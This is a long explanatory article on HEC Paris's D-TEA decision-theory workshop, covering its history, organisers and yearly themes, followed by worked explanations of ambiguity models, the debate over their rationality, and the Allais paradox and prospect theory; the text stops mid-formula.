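# D-TEA, the annual Paris workshop on Decision: Theory, Experiments and Applications

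## The workshop: how it began, who runs it and what it has covered

D-TEA (Decision: Theory, Experiments and Applications) is an annual academic workshop on decision-making. HEC Paris, a French business school, holds it in Paris in late spring or early summer. About a hundred economists, psychologists and other researchers attend, and about thirty of them present new papers over three days. The organisers say on D-TEA's *About Us* page that the aim is dialogue between theory, experimental findings and applications. They use "applications" broadly, to include both decisions that people actually make and model-building elsewhere in the social sciences.

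### Decision theory in one lottery

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they should choose, when they are unsure what will follow. For example, many people would rather take €40 than bet on a fair coin that pays €100 on heads and nothing on tails, even though the bet pays €50 on average.

The usual explanation starts with Daniel Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who in 1738 proposed measuring a person's satisfaction with a mathematical function, which economists call utility. Itzhak Gilboa, the HEC economist who has led D-TEA for most of its history, tells that story in HEC Paris' *Annual D-TEA Workshop Pays Posthumous Homage to Leading French Economist*. Suppose a person's utility from a sum of money is its square root. Then €100 has a utility of 10, nothing has a utility of 0, and €40 has a utility of about 6.3. The expected utility of an option is the sum of each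 outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For the coin, that is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Since 5 is less than 6.3, this person takes the €40, and would give up the coin for any sure sum above €25.

Theorists justify multiplying and adding in this way with axioms, which are conditions on preferences from which a formula follows. One axiom is transitivity, which requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is independence, which implies, for example, that someone who prefers the €40 to the coin also prefers a one-in-ten chance of the €40 to a one-in-ten chance of playing the coin. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy a short list of such axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Axioms let people debate simple conditions instead of a formula, and a philosopher can judge whether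 those conditions are reasonable while an experimenter can test them.

The coin is a case of risk, because everybody knows the probabilities. A bet that pays €100 for drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 red and black balls, in unknown proportions, is a case of ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), because nobody knows the probabilities. If the chance of red is *p*, the expected utility of a draw is 10*p*, so the draw is better than the €40 only when *p* is above about 0.63. Someone willing to say only that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7 gets expected utilities from 3 to 7, so the formula no longer determines which option is better.

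Ambiguity is the only theme the workshop has chosen twice. The Bayesian view, long standard in economics, is that a rational person can always settle on a single probability. HEC Paris' *Ambiguity Takes Center Stage at D-TEA 2019* gives real-world examples of ambiguity, including financial crises, global warming and elections. Gilboa argued at the 2019 meeting that in such cases it is often more rational to admit ignorance of the probabilities than to feign knowledge of them.

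### When did it start?

HEC Paris has published two counts of D-TEA's editions, and they do not agree. In HEC Paris' *D-TEA Conference*, on the 2014 meeting, that meeting is the sixth. The 2015 one is the seventh in HEC Paris' *D-TEA Conference 2015*, and the 2017 one is the ninth in HEC Paris' *D-TEA conference*. HEC Paris numbered 2019 the 11th and HEC Paris numbered 2021 the 13th. At one meeting a year, all five numbers put the first in 2009. (The 2019 article also dates the "inception" to 2008. Both dates could be right, if the organisers skipped a year or if 2008 was when they began planning.)

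Later sources use a lower count. HEC Paris' *D-TEA Marks its 10th edition with Homage to Pioneer David Schmeidler* describes 2022 as the tenth edition and the workshop as a decade old. The number is unlikely to be a headline error, because the article also quotes Gilboa calling it the tenth in a speech or interview. HEC Stories' *Decisions Under Uncertainty* is an interview with Gilboa on the eve of "the 11th annual D-Tea". The interview is undated, but it mentions a Stanford ranking from the previous year, which HEC elsewhere dates to June 2022, so the 11th must be 2023. This second count starts in 2013, as does the archive on the D-TEA website. A search for meetings from 2009 to 2012 found no programme, call for papers or report.

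The older count, which makes the 2014 meeting the sixth rather than the second, is probably right, because all the organisers were at hand to correct the write-up of that meeting. The 2013 meeting also doesn't look like a first attempt. D-TEA's programme for that year lists 36 talks over three days, including one by Thomas Sargent, a Nobel laureate in economics. According to RUD's *2013 Risk, Uncertainty and Decision Conference* page, the third day was held jointly with that conference, and HEC was running D-TEA with the École Polytechnique. Larry Samuelson, a Yale economist who spoke in 2013, recalled in 2022 that D-TEA had begun with "a much smaller group". That fits an earlier, more modest meeting better than the 2013 one, although the 2013 attendance is unknown. Perhaps a few small gatherings left no public record, and the organisers later began counting from the first one on their website.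 This is a guess, but a programme from one of the missing years would settle the matter.

### The organisers and their hosts

D-TEA lists eight people on its organising committee: Gilboa, Stefania Minardi, Mohammed Abdellaoui, Brian Hill, Emmanuel Kemel, Fan Wang, Rida Laraki and Jean-Marc Tallon. Most of them come from HEC's decision science group. Tallon is at the Paris School of Economics, which has often lent the workshop its rooms. Laraki, a specialist in game theory and voting, gave one of the two opening talks in 2017 and co-organised the 2018 meeting. Wang helped organise the 2018 meeting while a doctoral student at HEC, and presented a paper on comparing attitudes to ambiguity in 2019.

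In 2014 and 2015 the committee had five members, all from HEC: Abdellaoui, Gilboa, Hill, Minardi and the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin. Mongin had chaired the first session in 2013. Gilboa credits Mongin above all with showing the limits of John Harsanyi's case for maximising the sum of everyone's utilities. Mongin died in August 2020, aged 70, leaving several joint projects with Gilboa unfinished, and the organisers made the 2021 meeting a tribute to him.

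The other recurring figure is David Schmeidler, the mathematician and economist who built some of the first formal models of choice without known probabilities. He never appears on the committee lists, but Gilboa studied under him and then worked with him for some 40 years, and HEC Paris describes Schmeidler's presence as a mark of D-TEA from the start. Schmeidler spoke in 2013 on "Uncertainty and Rationality", chaired sessions in 2016 and 2017, and sat on the closing round table in 2020. In 2019 D-TEA shared a week and a building with the Risk, Uncertainty and Decision Conference (RUD), and both meetings honoured his 80th birthday, according to RUD's *2019 Risk, Uncertainty and Decision Conference* page. He died on 17 March 2022. That July, Massimo Marinacci of Bocconi University opened the workshop with a long account of Schmeidler's work.

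Some of the support came from the French insurer AXA, which endowed the chair in decision science that Gilboa held at HEC. AXA's research fund was also HEC's partner for the 2014 and 2015 meetings, and the 2015 meeting, on finance, took place on AXA's premises. In 2019 HEC Paris was still presenting the workshop as a place where abstract research could inform the choices of AXA's managers. Such research is of interest to insurers because some developments affect life and health policies but offer hardly any historical data from which to work out a probability. Gilboa's examples that year were autonomous cars, genetic discoveries and new medicines.

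Since 2016 the workshop has moved between academic hosts, mainly the Paris School of Economics and the Institut Henri Poincaré, a mathematics institute in the Latin Quarter.

### One room, half an hour each

The calls for papers from D-TEA (2022) onwards all describe the same format. There are no parallel sessions, so everyone can hear every talk. Talks last 30 minutes, which the organisers consider short, and the stated purpose is interaction. The workshop charges no registration fee and does not cover travel costs.

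All talks take place in a single room, which limits their number. Three days with twelve half-hour slots a day allow 36 talks, the number on the programme in 2013, 2014, 2015, 2017 and 2018. HEC Paris' *D-TEA Highlights Behavioral Economics in Decision-making* reports 60% more submissions in 2018 than in 2017, so with the number of slots unchanged, acceptance must have become much harder.

Attendance has changed less. HEC reports 100 participants for 2014, 94 for 2015, almost 100 for 2018 and 140 for 2019, and "well over 100" academics signed up in 2022. The highest figure is for 2019, the year of Schmeidler's birthday, when a second conference was meeting in the same building.

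The pandemic changed the workshop's format twice. In 2020 it ran on Zoom over four afternoons, with 40 contributed talks of 15 minutes, two longer invited talks and three round tables. In 2021 it took place both on Zoom and at the Paris School of Economics, and 50 speakers had 25 minutes each over five days.

The programmes list speakers largely in alphabetical order, starting from a different letter each year, with little regard to subject. In the tentative programme for 2025, Ani Guerdjikova speaks on the first afternoon about a formal language for people who are aware of different things, and Yoram Halevy follows after coffee with a high-stakes test of a famous paradox about risk (D-TEA, 2025). Whether or not the organisers intend it, theorists who come for the theory also hear the experimental work.

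The workshop's influence is difficult to measure. Lars Peter Hansen, who won the 2013 Nobel prize in economics and spoke at the workshop in 2015 and 2019, said in HEC Paris' *Q&A with Nobel Laureate Lars Hansen* that the informal conversations mattered greatly, and that others had picked up ideas of his that could now be used a little differently. Jianying Qiu of Radboud University, who first attended in 2018, called D-TEA one of the world's top three decision science conferences. Both remarks come from articles by the host school, which was unlikely to publish criticism of the workshop.

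### The themes, 2013 to 2023

Until 2023 each meeting had a theme, and papers on the theme had priority, though they never filled the programme. In 2016 and 2017 the programme was split evenly between talks on the theme in the mornings and other talks in the afternoons.

*Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2010) surveyed the field's major questions under five keywords: rationality, probability, utility, reasoning and group decision. The workshop's themes stay close to that list. Ambiguity, the 2013 theme, is a question about probability, and the financial crisis gave it some urgency. Kiyohiko Nishimura, a former central banker, spoke that year on financial stability under Knightian uncertainty.

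The 2014 D-TEA programme was titled "Individual Rationality, Group Rationality". Gilboa holds that rationality is a matter of subjective coherence, of people feeling that they have made the best decision they could, and is "not a medal of honor" for theorists to hand out. This view is easy enough to apply to one person, but it is much less clear what it means for a committee whose members have different goals and beliefs, or how far to trust a consensus when people agree on an action for incompatible reasons. The 2015 programme covered finance, with papers on asset prices under ambiguity and on what investors would pay to have long-run risk resolved early.

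The organisers chose "Beyond Revealed Preferences" as the 2016 theme. Economists have traditionally inferred what people want only from what they choose. Several speakers that year used other evidence: response times (Ian Krajbich), happiness (Andrew Clark) and genetics (Songfa Zhong). The 2017 theme was voting systems. D-TEA dedicated that meeting to Kenneth Arrow, who had died in February and whose impossibility theorem concerns the limits of any rule for combining individual rankings. Michel Balinski and Laraki opened the meeting with majority judgment, a method in which voters grade the candidates.

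The 2018 workshop, "Modes of Decision-making", covered how routine choices differ from deliberate ones, and how following a rule differs from reasoning from similar past cases. Gilboa's paper took Barack Obama's election as a precedent that changes which past cases people consider relevant. The workshop returned to ambiguity in 2019, and its 2020 topic was prospect theory, the best-known descriptive rival to expected utility. Paris School of Economics' *D-TEA Conference 2020 "Prospect Theory"* lists invited talks by Daniel Kahneman, one of the theory's two creators, and by Peter Wakker on the theory's history.

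The 2021 theme is "Determinants of Preferences" in Paris School of Economics' *D-TEA Workshop 2021 "Determinants of Preferences"* and "Determinants of Utility" in HEC's account, but the idea is the same. Textbooks treat utility as a black box that describes choices, and the organisers wanted to know what determines it. Gilboa, Minardi and Wang had a paper on one possible determinant, the values that people express when they buy things. A vegetarian will refuse a dish with one gram of meat, whereas someone who avoids plastic bags to protect dolphins may accept a single bag. They use this sharp response to the first gram to distinguish a value held for its own sake from one that serves a further end.

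Gilboa planned a 2022 meeting on complexity, with links to computer science and machine learning. HEC's article on that year's meeting is mostly about Schmeidler and mentions no theme, so it is unclear whether the meeting followed this plan. The 2023 theme was "Language and Representation". It covered how text affects decisions, how choices are described in natural and formal languages, and framing, where the wording of an option changes how much it attracts people.

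### Guests instead of themes

In October 2023 the organisers changed the arrangement. Their call for 2024, which D-TEA sent to its mailing list, announced that submitted papers would have no theme. A few invited speakers would instead talk "around the general theme of AI". The general description of the workshop changed too. The passage about an annual theme gave way to one about guests from other disciplines, on a different topic each year. (The old wording did not vanish at once. The same call sets a deadline for "theme papers", and the *About Us* page still promises a yearly theme.)

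The organisers gave no reason, but an invitation can bring in someone who would never have submitted a paper, whereas a theme selects among people who already do decision theory. The guests D-TEA lists for 2024 were the philosophers Daniel Andler and Christian List and the cognitive scientist Nura Sidarus. Only Andler's title mentions artificial intelligence; the other two are about free will and the sense of agency. List had given an ordinary talk at the workshop in 2016. The organisers dedicated the 2024 meeting to Kahneman, who had died that year.

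The 2025 guests came from fields further from decision theory. D-TEA lists Hugo Mercier of the CNRS, France's national research agency, on why humans reason; Joseph Sommer of Princeton on how people update beliefs and evaluate evidence; and Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University on testing neuroscientific theories of consciousness. Each had an hour, and there were also 30 contributed papers.

In 2026 the choice of guests moved back towards economics. The programme in HEC Paris' *D-TEA 2026* lists Carole Bernard on robust decision making and Jean-Edouard Colliard on Q-learning in financial markets (Q-learning is an algorithm that learns the value of each action from the rewards it has received). The third guest, Frank Riedel, spoke on Knightian uncertainty in insurance and portfolio choice. Riedel had given the first talk of the 2015 meeting as an ordinary speaker, on nearly the same subject,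 so the organisers evidently interpret "other disciplines" loosely.

| Year | Dates | Venue | Theme or dedication | Invited or opening speakers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 27–29 May | HEC, Porte de Champerret | Ambiguity | None listed | D-TEA |
| 2014 | 2–4 June | Paris Chamber of Commerce | Individual Rationality, Group Rationality | None listed | D-TEA |
| 2015 | 27–29 May | AXA | Decisions and Finance | None listed | D-TEA |
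| 2016 | 20–22 June | Paris Dauphine University | Beyond Revealed Preferences | None listed | D-TEA |
| 2017 | 29–31 May | Institut Henri Poincaré | Voting Systems; in memory of Kenneth Arrow | Balinski, Laraki (opening) | D-TEA |
| 2018 | 23–25 May | Institut Henri Poincaré | Modes of Decision-making | Not known | HEC Paris |
| 2019 | 3–5 June | Paris School of Economics | Ambiguity; Schmeidler's 80th birthday | Not known | HEC Paris |
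| 2020 | 16–19 June | Zoom | Prospect Theory | Kahneman, Wakker | Paris School of Economics |
| 2021 | 28 June–2 July | Paris School of Economics and Zoom | Determinants of Preferences; tribute to Mongin | None listed | Paris School of Economics |
| 2022 | Three days from 4 July | Paris School of Economics | Theme not confirmed (complexity planned); homage to Schmeidler | Marinacci (opening) | HEC Paris |
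| 2023 | 10–12 July | Institut Henri Poincaré | Language and Representation | Not known | D-TEA |
| 2024 | 17–19 June | Institut Henri Poincaré | No theme for papers; in memory of Kahneman | Andler, List, Sidarus | D-TEA |
| 2025 | 12–14 June | Paris School of Economics | No theme for papers | Mercier, Mudrik, Sommer | D-TEA |
| 2026 | 1–3 June | Paris (building not named) | None listed | Bernard, Colliard, Riedel | HEC Paris |

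A search in early December 2026 found no call for a 2027 meeting. The calls for the 2023, 2024 and 2025 meetings went out between June and October of the previous year, so any 2027 call would be later than those.

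## Theory: choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Theorists of ambiguity start from a theorem that excludes it, published in 1954 by the American statistician Leonard Savage. In Savage's model, a person chooses among acts, each of which determines what the person gets in every possible state of the world. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a list of axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. Nobody needs to know the true odds, because the probabilities are "entirely in the mind of a decision maker", as Hansen and Sargent write in *Acknowledging and pricing macroeconomic uncertainties*. An observer can infer them from the person's choices. For example, someone who would rather win €100 if it rains tomorrow than win €100 if it stays dry must think rain is more likely.

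The sure-thing principle is the axiom that causes the trouble. Under this principle, if two acts pay the same amount in some state, that amount should not affect the choice between them.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that break this principle and that many people find sensible. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball. Would you rather win €100 if it is red, or if it is black? Would you rather win €100 if it is either red or yellow, or if it is either black or yellow?

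Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, which uses an urn with the same numbers but other colours, gives the most common answers as red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. Both answers pick the bet with known odds, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

No single probability fits both answers. Preferring red to black means P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a €100 prize added for yellow, so by the sure-thing principle the addition should not have changed the preference between red and black.

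### The worst case in a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler's answer, published in 1989, was to let a person hold a set of priors, C, instead of one. The person values each act *f* by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min Eₚ[u(f)], over all p in C

This is maxmin expected utility. To apply it to the urn, let winning €100 have a utility of 100 and winning nothing a utility of 0. Every prior in the set gives red a probability of 1/3. Black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest.

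| Bet | Worst case in the set | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | All priors agree | 33.3 |
| Black | No black balls | 0 |
| Red or yellow | No yellow balls | 33.3 |
| Black or yellow | All priors agree | 66.7 |

Red beats black, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow", as Ellsberg expected. The rule looks absurdly pessimistic here only because the set of probabilities is so wide. Someone who is sure that the urn holds between 25 and 35 black balls values black at 27.8 and "red or yellow" at 61.1, and still makes both choices.

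Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms. They weakened the independence axiom so that it applies only to mixtures with a sure payoff, and they added a taste for hedging. If a fair coin decides whether you bet on black or yellow, your chance of winning is one third whatever the mix in the urn. The rule therefore values the coin toss at 33.3, although it values a bet on black or yellow alone at 0. A person with a single probability would never value the toss above the better of the two bets.

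Schmeidler's model, from the same year, keeps a single measure of likelihood but doesn't require it to add up. For example, black and yellow can each have a weight of 0 while "black or yellow" has a weight of 2/3. The person ranks an act's outcomes from best to worst and weights each by how much it adds to the running total weight, a calculation called a Choquet integral. With suitable weights, the model gives the same four values as the table.

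### When every model is wrong

A person who follows maxmin still trusts that the set contains the right model. In the urn, that means trusting the count of 30 red balls. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses this assumption to distinguish ambiguity from misspecification. A person facing ambiguity doesn't know which model in the set is right but is willing to assume that one of them is, while a person worried about misspecification isn't willing to assume that.

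The problem came up early at D-TEA because economists who advise central banks constantly face it. In 2013 Thomas Sargent presented "Four Types of Ignorance" (Hansen and Sargent 2015), joint work with Lars Peter Hansen. The paper concerns Milton Friedman's advice to be cautious when using a quantitative model to fine-tune the economy. A small example shows why caution can make sense. Suppose output is 1% below target and a stimulus of size *s* raises it by *bs*, where *b* has mean 1 and variance 0.25. The expected squared miss is (1 − *s*)² + 0.25*s*², which is smallest at *s* = 0.8, so the policymaker should try to close only 80% of the gap.

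That calculation assumes that the distribution of the response coefficient *b* is known. Hansen and Sargent examined Friedman's advice without that assumption. In one version, the policymaker doubts only the distribution of *b*. In another, the policymaker doubts the model's entire description of how the target moves.

Their way of handling the wider doubt comes from robust control, a branch of engineering. The decision maker starts from one reference model, *q*, and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other distribution *p*, but at a price:

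V(f) = min { Eₚ[u(f)] + θR(p‖q) }, over all p

R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, the average under *p* of log(*p*/*q*). It is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as they diverge. θ sets the penalty for moving *p* away from *q*, so a high θ means confidence in the model.

For an even bet on a utility of 0 or 100, with θ = 50, the worst *p* cuts the chance of winning from 50% to about 12%. Expected utility falls to 11.9 and the penalty adds 16.4, so the bet is worth 28.3 instead of 50. It is worth 47.5 at θ = 500 and 6.9 at θ = 10. According to *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026), economists use these "multiplier preferences" throughout macroeconomics and finance, and Tomasz Strzalecki supplied the axioms for them in 2011.

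Relative entropy helps in judging whether a value of θ is reasonable, because it also measures how quickly evidence would separate the two distributions. In the example it is 0.33 per play. If the pessimistic odds were the true ones, ten plays would typically favour them over even odds by more than 25 to 1. So θ = 50 is a lot of doubt about a bet one has watched many times, but not about a bet that will happen once.

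The penalty doesn't explain Ellsberg's choices by itself. With a single reference model that gives each colour a third, the bets on red and black both fall to 17.0 and both two-colour bets fall to 43.0, so the person is indifferent within each pair. Measuring the penalty from the nearest model in a set can account for both Ellsberg's choices and doubt about the count. Using the urn's full set and θ = 50 again, red is worth 17.0, black 0, "red or yellow" 17.0 and "black or yellow" 43.0. These values reproduce Ellsberg's pattern, and the bets whose odds can be counted also lose value because the person doubts the count.

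At the 2025 workshop, Fabio Maccheroni presented "Distributional Ambiguity and Misspecification", joint work with Hansen, Sargent and Massimo Marinacci. No paper of that title seems to be public, so it is unclear how the work combines ambiguity and misspecification.

### The Bayesian objection

The opening talk of the 2013 meeting, on ambiguity, was by one of the main critics of the ambiguity literature. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, both then at Northwestern University, had already attacked the whole approach in a 2008 working paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, which a journal published in 2009 as *The ambiguity aversion literature*. They used Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after hearing an analysis of it. They argued that Ellsberg's choices fail this test once time passes and new information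 arrives.

Their examples carry over to the urn above. A person with the full set of priors plans to bet on "black or yellow", worth 66.7. After the draw, someone announces that the ball isn't yellow, and the person can keep black or switch to red. When the person updates every prior by Bayes' rule, the chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Red is therefore worth 33.3 and black nothing, so the person switches and ends up with "red or yellow", the bet that looked worse at the start.

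Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider three people facing this problem. One who doesn't foresee the switch can lose money for certain. Given a choice between "red or yellow" for free and the two-stage bet for a fee of 1, this person pays the fee, later switches to "red or yellow", and so has paid 1 for a bet that was free, whatever the colour of the ball.

Someone who does foresee the switch will pay to avoid the announcement. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 66.7 to them without the announcement and 33.3 if they hear it first, so they would pay up to 33.3 not to hear it.

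A third person makes a plan and sticks to it. Suppose this person can pay in advance for yellow to win as well. At a price of 30, the best plan is to pay and then keep black if the ball isn't yellow, because 66.7 − 30 is more than the 33.3 from red alone. At a price of 40, the best plan is not to pay and to take red. On hearing "not yellow", the person has the same information and the same choice between red and black in both cases, but chooses differently because of money already spent or saved. Economics teachers call this the sunk cost error.

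Al-Najjar and Weinstein have a simpler explanation for Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, people who offer bets often know more than you do or can rig the odds, so it is wise to avoid a bet with unknown odds. Subjects bring that habit into the laboratory, even though nobody there is rigging the odds.

### The replies

The journal also published replies. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Marciano Siniscalchi (also at Northwestern, and another speaker in 2013) accepts that failing to foresee one's own switches is irrational, since it can lead to a sure loss. He defends the other two people. He points out that the sure-thing principle is equivalent to a pair of conditions on choice over time. Consequentialism means deciding only on what can still happen, and dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan that looked best at the start. The reversals are therefore not specific to maxmin, because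 anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices violates the principle and must sometimes give up one of the two conditions.

On this view, the person who pays to avoid the news still values information, but values the ability to commit to a plan more, and hearing the news would take that ability away. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated and rejected the comparison with smokers who throw away their cigarettes. They argued that a craving is a fact about the body, whereas a set of priors is a mental construct that people can change when it embarrasses them. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should let people reconsider and then accept whatever preferences remain.

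The central question seems to be whether ambiguity aversion is a taste or a way of reasoning. If it is a taste, paying for commitment is no odder than paying for insurance, but if it is a way of reasoning, a rational person should correct it. The sunk cost example seems to me harder to excuse than the refusal of information. Siniscalchi himself shares some of the critics' misgivings about giving up consequentialism.

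Applied economists mostly use a compromise due to Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who allow only sets of priors that cause no reversals for the news a person expects. In the urn example, their condition requires a prior that conflicts with the known fact that a third of the balls are red. Under one prior there are no black balls, so "not yellow" has a probability of 1/3. Under another there are no yellow balls, so red has a probability of 1/3 once yellow is ruled out. The set must then also contain the combination of the two, in which red has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

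Klaus Nehring concedes more in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009). He agrees that the existing models fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, and proposes that a rational person should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity. What counts as robust depends on the options available, so he considers some violations of the usual consistency conditions legitimate. He gave a talk under the same title at D-TEA in 2016.

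The critics, Al-Najjar and Weinstein, also concede in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. This is a large gap for an insurer or a central bank with no data, and it is why people wanted sets of priors in the first place.

### A trap for Bayesians

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers have long used the idea to argue that beliefs should follow the laws of probability. *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* (Catonini and Lanzani, 2022), presented in 2026, asks whether Bayesians, whose beliefs do follow those laws, can also be led to accept such bets if they misunderstand where their evidence comes from.

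In one example, Larry wants to see fireworks, which will be at the square, the marina or the park. Three bus lines, one to each place, arrive in a fixed order, and Larry takes whichever bus comes first. His destination is independent of where the fireworks are. When he arrives and finds none, he regrets not having taken the previous bus, which he now believes was the right one with probability 3/4. A bookmaker offers him a bet in which he wins 9 if he is right and loses 10 if the fireworks are at the remaining place. Larry expects to gain 0.75 × 9 − 0.25 × 10 = 4.25, so he accepts.

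Wherever the fireworks are, Larry gets there and makes no bet a third of the time, wins 9 a third of the time, and loses 10 a third of the time. On average he loses 1/3.

Catonini and Lanzani prove two general results. A person who updates by Bayes' rule, even with the wrong probabilities for the evidence, can't lose in every case, as long as they never believe something the evidence has ruled out. But they are safe from an average loss in every state of the world only if they update from a prior using the correct probabilities for the evidence. A bad prior alone doesn't expose them to this loss. A bookmaker can exploit someone who gets the probabilities for the evidence wrong, even with an imperfect model, if the errors in that model are small compared with the difference between the two people's models.

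Experience may not correct the mistake. In another example, a startup treats its milestones as independent when success tends to follow success. It still eventually learns whether it is a good firm, and it sees the overall success rate it expected, so nothing prompts it to change its model. Meanwhile, a venture capitalist can profit on average from both good and bad startups by choosing which contract to offer after each run of results.

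This weakens the claim that having a single probability protects a person from loss, but it doesn't show that maxmin is right, since everyone in the paper holds a single probability at each moment. The loss in Catonini and Lanzani's paper is also milder than the one in the classic argument, because it is an average over many people or many repetitions, so Larry might well win his bet.

### Magical thinking

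Under maxmin, the probabilities that people act on depend on the bet they choose. Someone who bets on black acts as if the urn held no black balls, and someone who bets on "red or yellow" acts as if it held no yellow ones. In *Magical thinking*, which Philipp Sadowski presented at D-TEA in 2016, Daley and Sadowski (2017) note that this is similar to their own model. In their model, people are optimistic, and their uncertainty is about another person.

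The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. For example, each might get €3 if both cooperate and €1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets €4 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player €1 more than cooperating, so standard theory predicts that everybody defects, but in experiments many people cooperate.

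In the model, a player believes with probability α that the opponent will make the same choice, whatever it is, and with probability 1 − α that the opponent decides independently. Suppose that half of independent opponents defect. For a player with α = 0.4:

- cooperating is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3) = 2.1;
- defecting is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 1.9.

The player with α = 0.4 cooperates. With α = 0.2, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.2, so the player defects. The threshold is α = 1/3, where the €2 advantage of matching on cooperation offsets the €1 gain from defecting once both are weighted. The assumption that half of all players defect is consistent if half have an α below 1/3. If a lone defector gets €5 and a lone cooperator loses €1, the threshold rises to 1/2, and the player with α = 0.4 also defects.

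Daley and Sadowski identify what one would have to observe to conclude that people behave like this. Their five axioms concern which action each player prefers in each version of the game. Adding a constant to all payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes nobody's choice (invariance). No player jumps from strictly preferring one action to strictly preferring the other as payoffs change gradually (continuity). Raising the gains from defecting never makes a willing defector cooperate (monotonicity). A player who makes the same choice in two games also makes it in any game between them (convexity).

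These four are enough to recover each player's α. Let *x* be the gain from defecting on a cooperator and *y* the gain from defecting on a defector, each divided by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. (In the game above, both are 1/2.) The axioms imply that the games in which a player is indifferent lie on a straight line. If *F* is the share of people with a lower α, the line is

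y = α / ((1 − α)F) − x(1 − F)/F

For a player with α = 1/3 and *F* = 1/2, this is *y* = 1 − *x*. An experimenter who found that line could infer *F* = 1/2 from its slope, and then α = 1/3 from its intercept.

The fifth axiom compares players, which is unusual in decision theory. It requires that when two players are each on the verge of switching, the one who defects more readily is more sensitive to *x*, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. This axiom ensures that a single distribution fits all players, who could otherwise each have their own belief about how common magical thinking is. Daley and Sadowski prove that the five axioms hold if and only if players behave as in the model, with a distribution smooth enough to give each game only one equilibrium cutoff.

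Daley and Sadowski cite an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which some players learned the opponent's move before choosing. These players cooperated less often than players who chose without knowing, even when they learned that the opponent had cooperated. The hope of influencing the opponent explains this result better than kindness does, although kindness might seem the more natural reason to cooperate. A player who hopes to influence the opponent has no reason to cooperate once the opponent has moved, whereas a player returning a kindness should cooperate more often after learning that the opponent cooperated.

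Daley and Sadowski treat the belief as a mistake, since neither player can affect the other. Some philosophers argue that cooperating need not be a mistake. Evidential decision theorists hold that if your opponent reasons much as you do, your choice is evidence of theirs, so if you cooperate, you should expect them to cooperate too. Causal decision theorists reply that you should defect, because your choice doesn't influence your opponent's even if it is evidence of it. In these games the evidential reasoner and the magical thinker make the same choices, so an experimenter who sees only the choices can't tell them apart.

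## Experiments: how people choose under risk and ambiguity

Ellsberg's urn is a problem for expected utility when the probabilities are unknown. The French economist Maurice Allais described a similar problem with known probabilities in 1953, eight years before Ellsberg. Experimenters still disagree about how often Allais's problem occurs and what causes it.

### The Allais paradox

You hold one of the 100 numbered tickets in a lottery. You choose between 1A and 1B, and separately between 2A and 2B. In Allais's original version, X was 100 million old francs, about $3.25 million today.

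| Your ticket | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 | X | 0 |
| 2–11 | X | 5X | X | 5X |
| 12–100 | X | X | 0 | 0 |

Many people choose 1A, which pays X for certain, and then 2B. But the two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay. Within each pair, those tickets pay the same under both options, so by the independence axiom they shouldn't affect the choice.

Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Choosing 1A means that 0.11*u*(X) > 0.10*u*(5X), so the utility of 5X is less than 1.1 times the utility of X. Choosing 2B means that it is more than 1.1 times the utility of X, so no utility function allows both choices.

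### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979 and the theme of D-TEA's 2020 meeting, can account for these choices. In this theory, people care about gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than their total wealth. They dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, a pattern called loss aversion. They also give unlikely events more weight than their probabilities warrant, and likely events less.

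Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates of the theory's parameters from 166 papers and 52,000 subjects. On average, the value of a gain of *x* is roughly proportional to *x*^0.67. They left out loss aversion, so we assume here that a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain.

A coin toss that wins €100 or loses €50 at even odds makes €25 on average. The gain has a value of 100^0.67 = 21.9 and the loss a value of −2 × 50^0.67 = −27.5, so the toss is worth 0.5 × 21.9 − 0.5 × 27.5 = −2.8 and the person refuses it. If the person has already written off the €50, refusing the toss means getting €50 back, which is worth 13.8. Accepting it means an even chance of €150 or nothing, which is worth 0.5 × 28.7 = 14.4. The person now accepts the same toss because the reference point is €50 lower.

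Even odds hide the effect of probability weighting. A common formula for the weights is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

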